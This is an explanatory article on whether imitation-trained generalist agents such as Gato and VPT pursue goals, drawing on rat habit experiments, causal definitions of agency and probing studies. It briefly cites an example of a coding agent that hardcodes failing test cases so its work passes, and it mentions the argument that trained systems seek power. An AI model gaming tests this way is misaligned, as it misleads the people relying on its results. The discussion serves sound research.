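# Imitation-trained and reward-trained generalist agents, and whether copying behavior produces goal pursuit

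## Demonstrations, rewards and what counts as pursuing a goal

A generalist agent is a single trained model that handles many kinds of task, such as playing video games, stacking blocks with a robot arm and captioning pictures. DeepMind's Gato and OpenAI's VPT, both from 2022, learned mainly by copying recorded behavior. Other agents learned by trial and error from a numerical reward. Still others learned to predict the actions that had accompanied a given score, and the user then asks for a high score. All of these agents look purposeful when they work, but it is less clear that all of them pursue goals. Whether they do affects how they will act outside the situations in their training data. It also matters for a long-running argument in AI safety that trained systems will tend to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. That argument depends on the system having a goal, and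 a system that reproduces what people did on similar occasions may not have one, or may have one only in a weaker sense.

### Two training objectives

A company might train a delivery robot on the routes of a human courier. At each step the robot receives an observation (a camera image, its position, the address on the docket) and issues an action, such as a steering command. The action changes the world slightly, a new observation arrives, and the loop continues until the robot hands over the parcel or runs out of time. One run of this loop is an episode. The robot's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed so far into a choice of action. Here the rule is a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. The company can also attach a number, the reward, to what happens at each step. For example, it could give 10 points for a parcel handed over and minus 1 for each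 minute on the road. The total over an episode is the return, so a six-minute delivery has a return of 4.

The courier's recordings make training possible without any such points. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define imitation learning as acquiring a policy from data about the behavior of one or more proficient agents, often pairs of a situation and the action that followed. Behavior cloning is the most direct form. It is ordinary supervised learning, in which the network predicts the action that the demonstrator, here the courier, took in each recorded situation. Write π(a | h) for the probability that the network gives to action a after a history h of observations and actions. The two objectives are then:

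Behavior cloning: minimize −Σ log π(a | h), summed over the recorded pairs of h and a.

Reinforcement learning: maximize E[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ], the average return over episodes in which π itself chooses the actions.

Cloning and reinforcement learning can produce different behavior at the same fork in the road. Suppose the courier took the High Street nine times and the canal path once. If the network gives the High Street probability p, the cloning loss at the fork is −9 log p − log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.9, so the network learns to match the courier's frequencies. Now suppose the High Street takes six minutes (a return of 4) and the canal path three (a return of 7). The expected return is 4p + 7(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0, so reinforcement learning trains the robot to take the canal path every time. If the canal path then floods and takes twenty minutes, its return falls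 to −10, and further reward training moves the robot back to the High Street. The cloning loss doesn't change, because the recordings are the same.

The update rules differ in the same way. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) works through REINFORCE, a classic algorithm that raises the log-probability of each action the policy took in proportion to the return that followed it. Cloning instead raises the log-probability of each of the courier's actions, with equal weight.

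Both signals usually come from a person. Santana describes a human expert who either evaluates what the learner does or demonstrates the task. Tedrake (2024) notes in *Underactuated Robotics* that learning from demonstrations needs no explicit reward function, though it mostly assumes that the demonstrator was close to optimal. The consequences of the courier's actions therefore influence cloned behavior, since the courier avoids dead ends and the recordings contain few of them. But the consequences of the cloned robot's own actions don't affect its training loss, even if it hits walls. Tedrake also counts the pretraining of large language models as behavior cloning, because they learn to predict the next word a human writer put down, so the contrast applies to them too.

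### Goals and habits in rats

A robot trained to copy a courier and a robot trained by reward may deliver equally well on the courier's usual streets, so an observer cannot tell from success there which kind of policy produced it. *Position* (2026), a paper on behavioral testing, gives the example of two coding agents that both make a program pass its tests, one by hardcoding the failing cases and the other by repairing the underlying fault. They get the same score but will behave quite differently on the next input.

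To separate such cases, a definition of goal pursuit has to include change. Goal pursuit is behavior that keeps bringing about an outcome when circumstances change and the usual actions would no longer produce it. This definition is operational, so it depends on what a system does under changed conditions and doesn't require consciousness. Goal pursuit also comes in degrees, since a system may cope with some changes and fail at others.

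Animal psychologists reached a similar idea when they asked why a trained rat presses a lever. The rat may press because pressing brings food, or past food may merely have trained a reflex to press whenever the lever is there. Both explanations predict the same pressing while the food keeps coming. Adams and Dickinson (1981) distinguished between them in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. They trained hungry rats to press for one food and also gave them a second food that did not depend on pressing. They then conditioned an aversion to the earned food in one group and to the free food in the other. When the lever came back but no longer delivered anything, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less. A later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so a general loss of appetite does not explain the difference.

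*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) explains why the food is withheld during the test. The rat never experiences the spoiled pellet as a result of pressing, so the drop in pressing has to come from having already learned that pressing yields this pellet. Psychologists call such pressing goal-directed. If the rat keeps pressing for a pellet it would refuse to eat, they call the pressing a habit. The drop after devaluation is often partial, which suggests that one behavior can be partly goal-directed and partly habitual.

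These experiments are useful for thinking about trained networks because they show that reward can produce either goal-directed behavior or habit. In one series from Bouton's laboratory, rats could earn pellets only during a 30-second tone. Their pressing was still goal-directed after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, although rats that press freely in long sessions can form a habit in about 360 rewarded presses. The predictability of the reward mattered. A habit formed when every tone brought at least one pellet, but pressing stayed goal-directed when only half of the tones did. Knowing that all of these rats had learned from reward was therefore not enough to tell whether they were pressing for the food.

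Devaluation tests only half of goal-directed action. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* (Griffiths, Morris and Balleine, 2014) describes such action as combining knowledge of what an action causes with the current value of the result. Experimenters test the causal half with contingency degradation. Rats learn that a lever earns one food and a chain another. The experimenter then also delivers one of the foods unearned, so that it is equally likely whether or not the rat acts. Rats cut back on the action that no longer makes its food more likely and carry on with the other.

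### A causal definition of agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases a formal account on the causal half. It defines an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects. A firm is an agent in this sense because it would set a different price if its customers reacted to prices differently. The definition excludes a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe, since the rock would be the same size even if the pipe were wider.

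Kenton and colleagues give the example of a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can step left or right, but the ground is icy, so it lands where it intended with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Stepping right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and stepping left with probability 0.3. If the cheese is instead on the right with probability 0.1, the chances of success swap, and a mouse that learns of the change steps left. Making the ice so slippery that the mouse usually lands on the wrong side has the same effect. In their procedure, an experimenter changes one causal mechanism at a time, such as how slippery the ice is or where the cheese is likely to be, and checks whether the mouse's decision rule changes in response.

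An experimenter can use the same procedure to tell an end from a means. If the experimenter makes eating independent of where the mouse stands, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, so its position was only a means of getting the cheese.

A system can adapt to a change that happens before its policy is fixed, but it may be unable to adapt to one that happens afterwards. In Kenton and colleagues' example, an existing thermostat will not adjust if its heater is swapped for a cooler, although its designers would have built it differently had they known about the swap. On their account, the thermostat together with its design process is an agent, but the thermostat alone is not. Similarly, they consider the reinforcement learning training process an agent, but generally not the finished policy, since its weights no longer change.

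This reasoning has an odd result when applied to cloning. Retraining the delivery robot on the same recordings after a street closes produces the same robot. The system adapts only through the courier, who has to record new routes.

For a frozen network, the verdict is tentative, because a policy that takes in its own recent history can detect that its commands have unusual effects and act differently within the episode, with no change to its weights. Whether a given network does this has to be tested by experiment.

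### Three tests for a delivery robot

The recovery test puts an agent in a state that its demonstrators never visited and checks whether it still reaches the outcome. *Place vs. Response Learning* draws a similar contrast between rats that have learned to make a particular turn and rats that steer toward a place. When started from the opposite side of the maze, a rat that repeats its old turn ends up in the wrong arm. An engineer could test the robot by setting it down in a walled yard that the courier never entered, with the usual address on the docket. A robot that pursues delivery finds its way out and to the door, while one that only copies does whatever its network associates with the most similar-looking recordings, which might be to drive into the wall. Success wouldn't prove that the robot pursues delivery, because it may have reached a familiar street by chance and resumed copying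 there.

The changed-dynamics test keeps the goal the same but changes how actions affect the world. The engineer reverses the robot's steering, so a command to turn left turns it right. Steering corrections copied from the demonstrations now make every error worse. To pass, the robot has to detect the reversal from the effects of its own commands and compensate.

The changed-payoff test corresponds to devaluation, in which the experimenter removes an outcome's value or moves it elsewhere and checks whether the agent stops pursuing that outcome. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes how to do this with an AI agent. The experimenter either sets the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase or tells the agent that the outcome is now worthless, and then tests without feedback so that the agent can't learn from the test itself.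 A cloned robot never had a reward to set to zero, so it has to be given the new information as an observation, such as a message halfway through the trip that the customer has moved to another street. A robot that keeps heading for the old door after the message is showing something like a habit.

A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. A thermostat warms a room again after someone opens a window, which is a kind of recovery, but if the heater began to cool the room instead, the thermostat would keep it running and make the room colder.

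Several things can spoil the results. If the courier's recordings include canceled orders, a robot that turns back on a cancellation may only be copying, so the test has to use a change that the recordings lack. A robot may also fail to react to a closed bridge because it has no camera or lacks the necessary skill, rather than because it lacks the goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) treats lack of skill as a confounder and runs ordinary capability tests before altering the environment. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly distinguishes having a capability from using it toward a given goal. The robot's choices must also affect the outcome. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives the example of a stone that supposedly craves cheese. The stone cannot move, so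 nothing it does could count as worse than optimal. Finally, Schulz and Scheuber warn that devaluation tasks are simple and that a simple task has many possible solutions, so behavior alone is weak evidence about the mechanism behind it. Varied tests narrow the possibilities but don't eliminate this problem.

### Three claims about a trained model

A robot that passed all three tests across many kinds of change would behave as if it had a goal. Behavioral experiments can support this claim because it is about behavior.

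Saying that a model represents someone's goal is a separate claim. It means that the network contains information about what some agent is trying to achieve. A program that only predicts the courier's next turn, and does not control a vehicle, might encode the courier's destination because the destination helps predict the turns. Researchers look for such information with probes, small models that predict a fact from a network's internal activity. The 2026 study of language model agents used probes alongside its behavioral tests. Finding the information does not show that the network acts on it. In the neuroscience literature, *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice* counts an action as goal-directed only if goal representations select and regulate behavior. To test this in the robot, researchers could overwrite the encoded address and observe where the robot drives.

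The strongest claim is that a model pursues a goal of its own. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) defines agency in roughly this way, as behavior driven by the system's own objective, and explains why it is hard to establish. If the objective came in the input, the input and the training already explain the behavior without a further objective inside the system. According to the paper, no known experiment on deceptive behavior had settled the matter. The robot gets its address from a docket every morning, so it could pass every test above and still have only a goal supplied from outside, like a thermostat whose owner sets the dial.

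A demonstrator such as the courier pursues goals. A network that learns to predict the courier well might pick up only the courier's habits, or it might also learn to represent what the courier is trying to do. Even then, it would be unclear whether the network's own actions would serve that goal when the courier's usual actions fail, and whether the goal would be the network's own in any sense. The same questions apply to a network trained with reward, and the rats are a reason not to assume the answers there either.

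## How Gato and VPT learned by copying, and what they could do

Gato mostly copied other programs that had learned from reward, while VPT copied people playing the video game Minecraft. Neither network received any reward while learning to copy, so anything it learned about success had to come from the recordings it copied.

### Turning 604 tasks into one prediction problem

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, a network with 1.2 billion parameters that DeepMind trained on 604 tasks, including Atari games, control of simulated robots, navigation in 3D worlds and block stacking with a real robot arm. Gato also learned from text and captioned images. It is a transformer, the design behind large language models, and it predicts the next item in a sequence. To train Gato on everything at once, the team converted the data into sequences of tokens, the units that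 a transformer takes in and produces.

Gato converts each kind of data differently. Text becomes word fragments from a vocabulary of 32,000. Images are split into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and a button press becomes a small integer. Motor commands range from −1 to 1, divided into 1,024 equal bins. A command of 0.3 falls in bin 665, and adding 32,000 to distinguish it from text gives token 32,665. Each time step consists of the observation tokens, a separator and the action tokens.

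The training loss for a sequence of tokens s₁, s₂, … is:

L = −Σ mₗ log p(sₗ | s₁, …, sₗ₋₁)

Here mₗ is 1 if token l is text or a recorded action, and 0 otherwise. On control tasks, this is the behavior cloning loss from the courier example. The mask leaves predictions of the next camera image or joint reading out of the loss, so nothing in the loss directly trains the network to predict an action's effects on the world. The network may still learn some of this where it helps predict the demonstrator's next action.

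Many of the tasks look alike. A simulated arm may have the same joints and camera in dozens of them, so the network needs a cue to identify the task. In training, 25% of the sequences began with a prompt, an excerpt from another episode in which the same source agent did the same task. Half of the prompts came from the end of the episode, where the finished result is often visible, and Reed and colleagues regard these prompts as a form of goal conditioning. The other half came from random points. When they evaluated Gato, they prompted it with the start of a successful demonstration, which also reduces the risk that the network will infer the wrong task from its own actions.

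The prompt must fit in a window of 1,024 tokens, which is very short for tasks with images. The recordings from the real robot contain about 980 million tokens in 15,700 episodes of 400 steps, or roughly 156 tokens per step. The window therefore covers six or seven steps, about a third of a second of movement. A memory added at run time extends this somewhat.

### How reward entered Gato's training data

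Most of Gato's control data came from specialist reinforcement learning agents, each trained on one environment. DeepMind recorded them while they were still learning, so the raw recordings mix clumsy early episodes with skilled later ones. The team kept only episodes whose return was at least 80% of the expert return, defined as the specialist's highest average return over a long run of consecutive episodes.

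Suppose the expert return in a game is 100 and three recorded episodes scored 40, 82 and 100. The filter discards the first and keeps the other two. The network copies every action in those two with equal weight, including whatever mistakes left the second episode 18 points short. In symbols, training minimizes −Σ w log π(a | h), where w is 1 for actions from episodes above the threshold and 0 for the rest.

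Filtered cloning therefore resembles a crude version of REINFORCE, which also weights actions by return. However, REINFORCE scores episodes that the learner produces, so it can discourage the learner's mistakes. Gato's filter scores other agents' episodes only once, before training starts, so it can't discourage bad habits that Gato develops but none of the specialists had.

Reward therefore shaped Gato twice, first by training the specialists and then by selecting among their episodes. Gato's game scores are evidence that a network can learn by copying what other agents learned through reinforcement learning. They are much weaker evidence of what Gato would have learned from ordinary human recordings.

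### Gato on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Reed and colleagues ran Gato 50 times on each simulated control task and scaled its average score from 0% for a random policy to 100% for the expert. It scored above 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. On Atari, it matched or beat the average human in 23 games, though the specialists that generated the data did better. On Meta-World, a collection of robot-arm tasks, it scored above 50% on 44 of 45 tasks but above 90% on only three.

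All of these tasks were in the training data. The scores show that one network can store hundreds of skills and use a prompt to select among them, but not what it does when a skill stops working. A stacking benchmark on the real robot tested Gato slightly beyond the training data, using five sets of blocks with shapes it had not been trained on. Gato stacked the blocks in 24.5% of attempts with one set and 66.5% with another. An agent cloned on stacking alone succeeded in 23% and 66%, so learning hundreds of other tasks made little difference to Gato's stacking.

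To study new tasks, the team removed four tasks from the training data: swinging up a pole on a cart, a robot-arm assembly task, foraging for apples in a 3D world, and Atari boxing. Ideally, the model would have learned each task from a demonstration in the prompt, but useful demonstrations did not fit in the context window. In early trials in new environments, prompting did not significantly improve performance.

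The team therefore fine-tuned the network, continuing its training on a small set of demonstrations of the new task. They used a smaller version with 364 million parameters to save computing time. For the pole and assembly tasks, a network first trained on all of Gato's other data did best. For the apples, earlier training on similar 3D worlds alone was enough to approach the maximum reward. For boxing, earlier training gave no benefit, and a network that started from scratch seemed to do better. Reed and colleagues suspect this is because boxing looks too different from everything else.

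One Gato experiment changed the goal of a familiar task. Every stacking episode in Gato's original data showed the robot putting the red block on the blue one. To teach it to put blue on green instead, people used a 3D mouse to guide the real robot through 500 demonstrations, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes. After fine-tuning on these and some simulated demonstrations, Gato succeeded in 60% of attempts. A network trained from scratch on the blue-on-green data succeeded once in 200 attempts, or 0.5%.

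The network trained from scratch consistently moved toward the blue block and occasionally got it onto the green one, but it almost never produced a stable stack. It had learned which blocks to use but lacked the dexterity to stack them. Gato's earlier training seems to have supplied that dexterity, while the new target came from the new demonstrations. The experiment is good evidence that manipulation skills transfer to a new goal, but not that Gato can take up a new goal by itself, since people first had to show it the new behavior 500 times.

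### Labeling 70,000 hours of Minecraft video

People have posted a huge amount of Minecraft footage online, but behavior cloning needs actions to predict, and the videos don't record which keys the players pressed. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022), from OpenAI, used a second network to fill in the missing actions.

They began by paying contractors to play while software recorded the screen, the keys and the mouse. On 1,962 hours of this play they trained an inverse dynamics model, a network that looks at a stretch of video and infers the action taken at each frame. The important difference from a policy is that the inverse dynamics model can also look at later frames:

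Inverse dynamics model: p(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, …, oₜₙₐₗ), with all the frames o of the clip as input.

Policy: π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ), with only the frames up to the present.

It is much easier to identify a key press when later frames are available. If the inventory is closed in one frame and open in the next, the player pressed the inventory key. A policy has to predict that key press beforehand by guessing that the player is about to craft something. Baker and colleagues write that cloning therefore requires inferring the player's intent from past frames alone. The inverse dynamics model was about a hundred times more data-efficient than a cloned policy trained on the same recordings. It identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy, and later experiments suggested that 100 hours of contractor play would have been nearly as useful as 1,962 hours.

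The team then collected about 270,000 hours of video and filtered it to about 70,000 hours of clean footage from the game's survival mode. The inverse dynamics model labeled every frame, and a policy with half a billion parameters learned to predict the labels by ordinary behavior cloning. The policy acts 20 times a second through the same mouse and keyboard interface that a person uses.

The resulting policy could chop down trees, turn the logs into planks and make a crafting table from the planks, a sequence that takes a proficient player about 50 seconds and 970 actions. It also swam, hunted animals, ate mushrooms and looted village chests. But it made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, while the contractors averaged 5.44.

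This gap is probably due partly to a lack of skill, but the objective may also contribute, since a cloned network matches how often players do things, as the delivery robot did with the courier's routes. Players in the videos were often well past needing a table, so a low count of tables doesn't necessarily mean that the network often tried to make one and failed.

The policy also failed to match how often the contractors acted. The contractors pressed nothing in about 35% of frames, but early versions of the cloned policy often did nothing in as many as 95%. The team reduced this problem by deleting idle frames from the training data. As with Gato's filter, people who knew what good play looks like improved the result by changing what the network copied.

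### Narrower recordings and more crafting

If the cloned policy reproduces the mixture of behavior in its data, changing that mixture should change how it plays. Baker and colleagues tested this by continuing the cloning on two narrower sets of recordings. The first contained the opening minutes of videos whose descriptions suggested a fresh start with phrases such as "new world". The second contained about 420 hours of sessions in which contractors had 10 minutes to build a basic house from scratch.

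| Change compared with the original policy | Video openings | House building |
|---|---|---|
| Crafting tables | 2.5 times | 213 times |
| Planks | 6.1 times | 59 times |
| Logs | 4.3 times | 7 times |
| New kinds of tool | none | wooden and stone tools |

The house recordings had a far larger effect and brought out behavior that the original policy had not shown, including making stone tools, which takes a proficient player about 2.3 minutes and 2,790 actions. Stone tools appeared only when the first stage of broad cloning had used the full 70,000 hours.

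A 213-fold increase from 0.19 crafting tables an hour is about 40 an hour, some seven times the contractors' rate in ordinary play. A crafting table is reusable, so a player who wants tools rarely needs that many. The house recordings always start in a new world, where players craft early, and the fine-tuned policy may have kept returning to what players do at that stage. The counts cannot confirm this explanation, but copied habits explain them at least as easily as the pursuit of better tools does.

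The policy had no input for a task, and Baker and colleagues write that they "cannot ask the model to perform specific tasks". Adding captions from the videos as an input made the policy only weakly steerable. To get more crafting tables, they had to change the recordings it learned from or reward it for items. They used rewards in a later stage of reinforcement learning, which led to the agent making diamond pickaxes.

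### Cloned game agents in 2025 and 2026

Later projects applied the same approach to many games at once. In *Pixels to Play*, Yue, Green and colleagues (2025) trained a policy called Pixels2Play on recorded play and on public videos that an inverse dynamics model had labeled. The team had no automatic scoring for most of the games, so they watched the policy play and judged that it handled simple Roblox games and old MS-DOS games at the level of a novice.

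Adding the labeled videos to a tenth of the human recordings lowered the policy's perplexity on play outside its training data from 1.40 to 1.08, where 1 would mean perfect prediction. But better prediction did not guarantee better play. An earlier version had scored well on such measures but played poorly because it had learned to repeat its previous key press. The team fixed this by hiding past actions from the network.

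By January 2026 the project had grown to more than 8,300 hours of human play and models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (Yue, Salia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest model completed a hovercraft course in 36.8 seconds on average, against 41.1 for the smallest, and that human judges preferred its play. This version could also take short text instructions. To create instructions for the training data, the team used a commercial vision-language model to infer from the recordings what instruction might have led the player to act that way. In effect, this added an estimate of the player's goal to the data.

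One of their experiments tested the policy, which has no such estimate, in a maze in the shooter Quake where a player has to press three red buttons on the walls to open a door. The policy often missed some of the buttons. When the team added the instruction "press the red button", the success rate rose substantially for every model size, although they ran each condition only five times.

Yue and colleagues explain the misses by the fact that cloning counts errors equally on every frame. A one-minute run contains 1,200 frames, and pressing the buttons might take up 20 of them. A network that predicts the actions in the other 1,180 frames well has a low loss, even if it misses every button and never gets through the door. If it were trained with a reward for opening the door, the reward would depend on those 20 frames. The instruction helps because the network has learned which actions usually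 accompany such words. The team notes that it can follow only simple instructions similar to those in training.

*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) is larger still, with a policy trained on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. The team did not need an inverse dynamics model because they chose videos that show a live picture of the player's controller in a corner of the screen. A separate network read the buttons and joysticks from that picture, with 96% accuracy for the buttons. The team then covered the picture so that the policy could not learn to read the actions from it. They also had trouble with idleness, so they kept only stretches in which the player was active at least half of the time.

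NitroGen completed on average between 38% and 62% of its tasks without tuning to particular games, depending on the style of game and type of task. It did about equally well in games with fixed levels, which it might have memorized, and in games that generate new levels for each run. This is reasonable evidence that it learned more than fixed routes.

To measure transfer, the team left one game out of training, fine-tuned the policy on recordings of that game, and compared it with an identical network trained only on those recordings. With 30 hours of recordings from a 3D role-playing game, the pretrained policy completed 73.3% of the combat tasks, against 48.3% for the other network. The figures were 60% and 48% for navigation, and 66.6% and 63.3% for tasks specific to the game. Pretraining therefore helped most where the new game resembled the earlier ones, as it had for Gato.

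These figures describe faster learning from new demonstrations, which is different from playing an unfamiliar game straight away. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, treats transfer to an unseen game as a separate test from sharing one network among many games. In one result it cites for this harder test, a model with 4 billion parameters learned from rule-based programs in two or three browser games. On the first task of two new games, it then succeeded in 26 and 24 of 30 runs, compared with 19 and 12 for the best baselines. But a new game can change the look, controls and objective all at once, so success or failure doesn't show which of these changes the agent handled.

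### The three tests

The recovery, changed-dynamics and changed-payoff tests change one thing at a time. How a cloned agent could respond depends on what its policy receives as input and on whether a user can specify a task:

| Agent | Input to the policy | How a user specifies the task |
|---|---|---|
| Gato | Recent observations and its own recent actions | A demonstration as a prompt |
| VPT | Past frames | No way to do so |
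| Pixels2Play, 2025 | Past frames, with its own actions hidden | No way to do so |
| Pixels2Play, 2026 | Past frames and its own actions | A short text instruction |
| NitroGen | A single frame | No way to do so |

None of the teams ran a controlled recovery test. Gato's new block shapes, VPT's freshly generated worlds and NitroGen's generated levels all changed the scene, but the demonstrators had faced scenes of the same kind. The most direct evidence comes from the 2026 version of Pixels2Play. When it got stuck, a person took over, steered it back to a normal situation and handed back control. The team added these corrections to the training data, making up less than 1% of the total. Because this fix works by giving the policy demonstrations of how to escape, it doesn't show how the policy would do in a trap that nobody had shown it how to escape.

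Nobody ran a changed-dynamics test either. NitroGen would very likely fail one, because its policy chooses the next 16 actions from a single frame, with no record of its earlier actions. If an experimenter reversed the joystick, no single frame would show the change, so the policy would keep steering the wrong way. Magne and colleagues found that adding past frames brought no benefit on their tasks, which suggests that the tasks seldom required this kind of adjustment. Their data contained some variation in dynamics, because players set up their controllers differently, but a single frame doesn't show which setup is in use.

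VPT and the 2025 version of Pixels2Play receive a series of frames and could in principle detect that the view is turning strangely, but they would have to guess which command caused it because their inputs don't include their own commands. Gato and the 2026 version of Pixels2Play receive both commands and results. Gato's training data also included simulated environments with randomized physics, which might teach a network to adjust. Gato is therefore the most likely of these agents to adjust, but its published scores are averages over whole tasks and don't measure adjustment within an episode.

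A changed-payoff test needs some way to tell the agent that an outcome has lost its value. VPT and NitroGen could get this information only from the game's screen. Pixels2Play could receive a new instruction halfway through a maze, but Yue and colleagues only compared runs with and without one fixed instruction, and pressing the buttons opened the door in both conditions. After training in which the robot had only ever put red on blue, Gato could receive a prompt taken from the end of a blue-on-green episode. If it then reached for the blue block, it would be responding to a goal it had never seen anyone pursue. Reed and colleagues instead fine-tuned the network on the new task, which changes the policy. Their 60% success rate therefore doesn't show whether Gato would stop pursuing an outcome that had lost its value, just as training a rat to press a second lever doesn't show whether it would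 stop pressing the first one after its food had lost its value.

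## Whether predicting a goal-directed demonstrator requires representing its goal

Gato, VPT and their successors learned to predict actions, and most of the people and programs they copied were pursuing goals. To predict such a demonstrator well, a network might have to represent its goal. For example, two couriers at the same corner will turn different ways if they are delivering to different addresses, so a network can predict the turn better if it has information about the destination. If the recordings leave the destination out, the network can still infer it from the route so far. This inference lowers the cloning loss, so training should favor it.

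### Inferring a destination from a few steps

Suppose that couriers deliver to a bakery and a clinic in a town whose streets form a grid. The bakery is a long way off, mostly to the east, and the clinic is equally far off, mostly to the north. Because of traffic, a courier bound for the bakery steps east only 80% of the time and north the other 20%. A courier bound for the clinic does the reverse. Half of the trips go to each door, and they start from many different corners, so the current corner reveals little about the destination. The recordings don't include the docket. The best possible prediction of the next action a, given the history h, is then an average over the possible destinations g:

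p(a | h) = Σ p(g | h) p(a | h, g)

Before the first step, each destination has probability 0.5, so the chance of a step east is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. If the courier steps east, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the bakery to (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. The chance that the next step is also east becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The same calculation gives the later rows:

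| Steps so far | Probability of the bakery | Probability that the next step is east |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| East | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| East, east | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| East, east, north | 0.80 | 0.68 |

A network that ignores the history can only predict 50% for each direction, which gives an average loss of 0.69 per step. Inferring the destination lowers the loss on the second step to 0.63. As the history grows, the loss approaches 0.50. No network can get below that because the couriers take random detours.

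### When a table predicts just as well

A simpler method, counting steps, makes the same predictions. Each step east multiplies the odds of the bakery by four and each step north divides them by four, so only the surplus of east steps over north steps matters. A table with one row for each surplus would match the best predictor exactly. For a surplus of two, it would list a 0.76 chance of going east. The table does not mention a bakery or a clinic. Yet a probe could read the likely destination from a network that only counts steps, because the count is correlated with the destination.

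More generally, a table of histories and action frequencies predicts as well as any method can, as long as the recordings cover every history that comes up. More recordings of trips to the same two doors would only make its frequencies more precise. The table fails when there are too many different situations to record. Suppose the door changes from trip to trip and the network sees it on a map. A 10-by-10 grid has 9,900 combinations of courier position and door, or about 10 million if ten of the streets can each be open or closed. Recordings with 100,000 steps would cover at most 1% of those 10 million, and the table would have no entry for the rest. If a network still predicts well on combinations it never saw in training, it can't be relying on such a table.

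The network may still be using something less than a plan. The rule "step toward the door, and turn left if the street is closed" would predict many of the new cases correctly. A network that follows this rule needs the door's location, so it represents the goal in a weak sense, but the rule would fail in a long dead end. Training on varied destinations therefore rewards a network for using information about the goal, and adding varied obstacles rewards it for finding routes. Some researchers, including David Krueger, expect good enough imitators to become planners for reasons like these. Researchers have looked inside trained networks to find out what they learned.

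### What imitation-trained networks encode

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) applies the goal-inference argument to language models. People write with beliefs and aims, and inferring both can help a network predict their next words. Andreas claims that language models sometimes form partial representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations influence the text the models produce.

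Andreas illustrated the claim with a toy encyclopedia. Each article lists ten statements that its author believes, without identifying the author. Some authors believe one set of statements, some believe another, and some believe everything in both sets, including statements that contradict each other. Andreas trained a small network to predict the text of 10,000 articles. Partway through an article, a probe could identify the type of author from the network's internal activity with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average internal state for the first type of author, it produced statements fitting that type 89% of the time.

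These authors have beliefs but no goals, so Andreas illustrates goals with an experiment in which a language model answered questions that people on the internet often get wrong. The model answered truthfully about 38% of the time with a standard prompt, 58% with a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith who wanted to be truthful, and under 20% with a prompt containing conspiracy theories. The same network can therefore write as if it had different aims, depending on whose text it seems to be continuing. Andreas concludes that the toy network as a whole is not an agent, since its beliefs change from one article to the next, although it can be made to act like one of its authors. Training on many demonstrators with different goals also causes problems for cloning.

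In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained networks to imitate real people by predicting the next character in the written records of 16 million games from the chess site Lichess. The networks never saw a board and received no rules and no reward for winning. Probes on the larger network nevertheless identified the contents of each square with 99.6% accuracy and distinguished strong players from weak ones with 90.5% accuracy. Probes on an untrained network reached 74.7% and 69.3%.

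Karvonen then altered the internal board by editing the network's internal activity to erase a piece it was about to move, but left the written record unchanged. The network's next moves were legal on the altered board 92% of the time, up from 40.5% without the edit, so the network uses its internal board to choose moves. This is strong evidence that copying can produce a working representation of facts that the data never state directly. It is weaker evidence about goals, because nearly all chess players have the same goal and the network rarely has to infer each player's goal to predict their moves.

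### Look-ahead and plans

If a demonstrator plans, a network may copy it better by anticipating later moves. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network, which proposes moves, with a search program, which tries out sequences of moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the network with the search switched off. The network was trained by supervised learning to match the search results of an earlier version of Leela, so it is a clone of a program that looks ahead. Reward shaped its training data indirectly, as it did for Gato, because Leela's search relies on estimates learned from the results of games.

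The team collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker network did not. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered position, for example by removing a piece. They then ran the network on the original puzzle, but replaced its internal activity for one square with the activity from the altered position. If the network looks ahead, the square where its own second move would land should matter more than most. Replacing the activity there had an average effect large enough to lower the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Doing the same for the most influential of the ordinary squares would have lowered it only to about 37%. A probe also predicted the second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained network.

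These results show that the network represents a later move and uses it to choose the current one. Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play per puzzle, so their results don't show that the network compares alternative lines, as a full search would. They also chose hard puzzles that the network solves, where look-ahead is most likely to appear.

For comparison, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent trained on reward. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and one bad push can make the level impossible. The agent has no built-in model of the game. They define planning as forming plans, evaluating them by predicting their consequences and acting on them. Using probes, they could predict from the network's activity for each square whether the agent would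 later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Together these predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the agent was made to wait five steps before moving, and the agent sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked.

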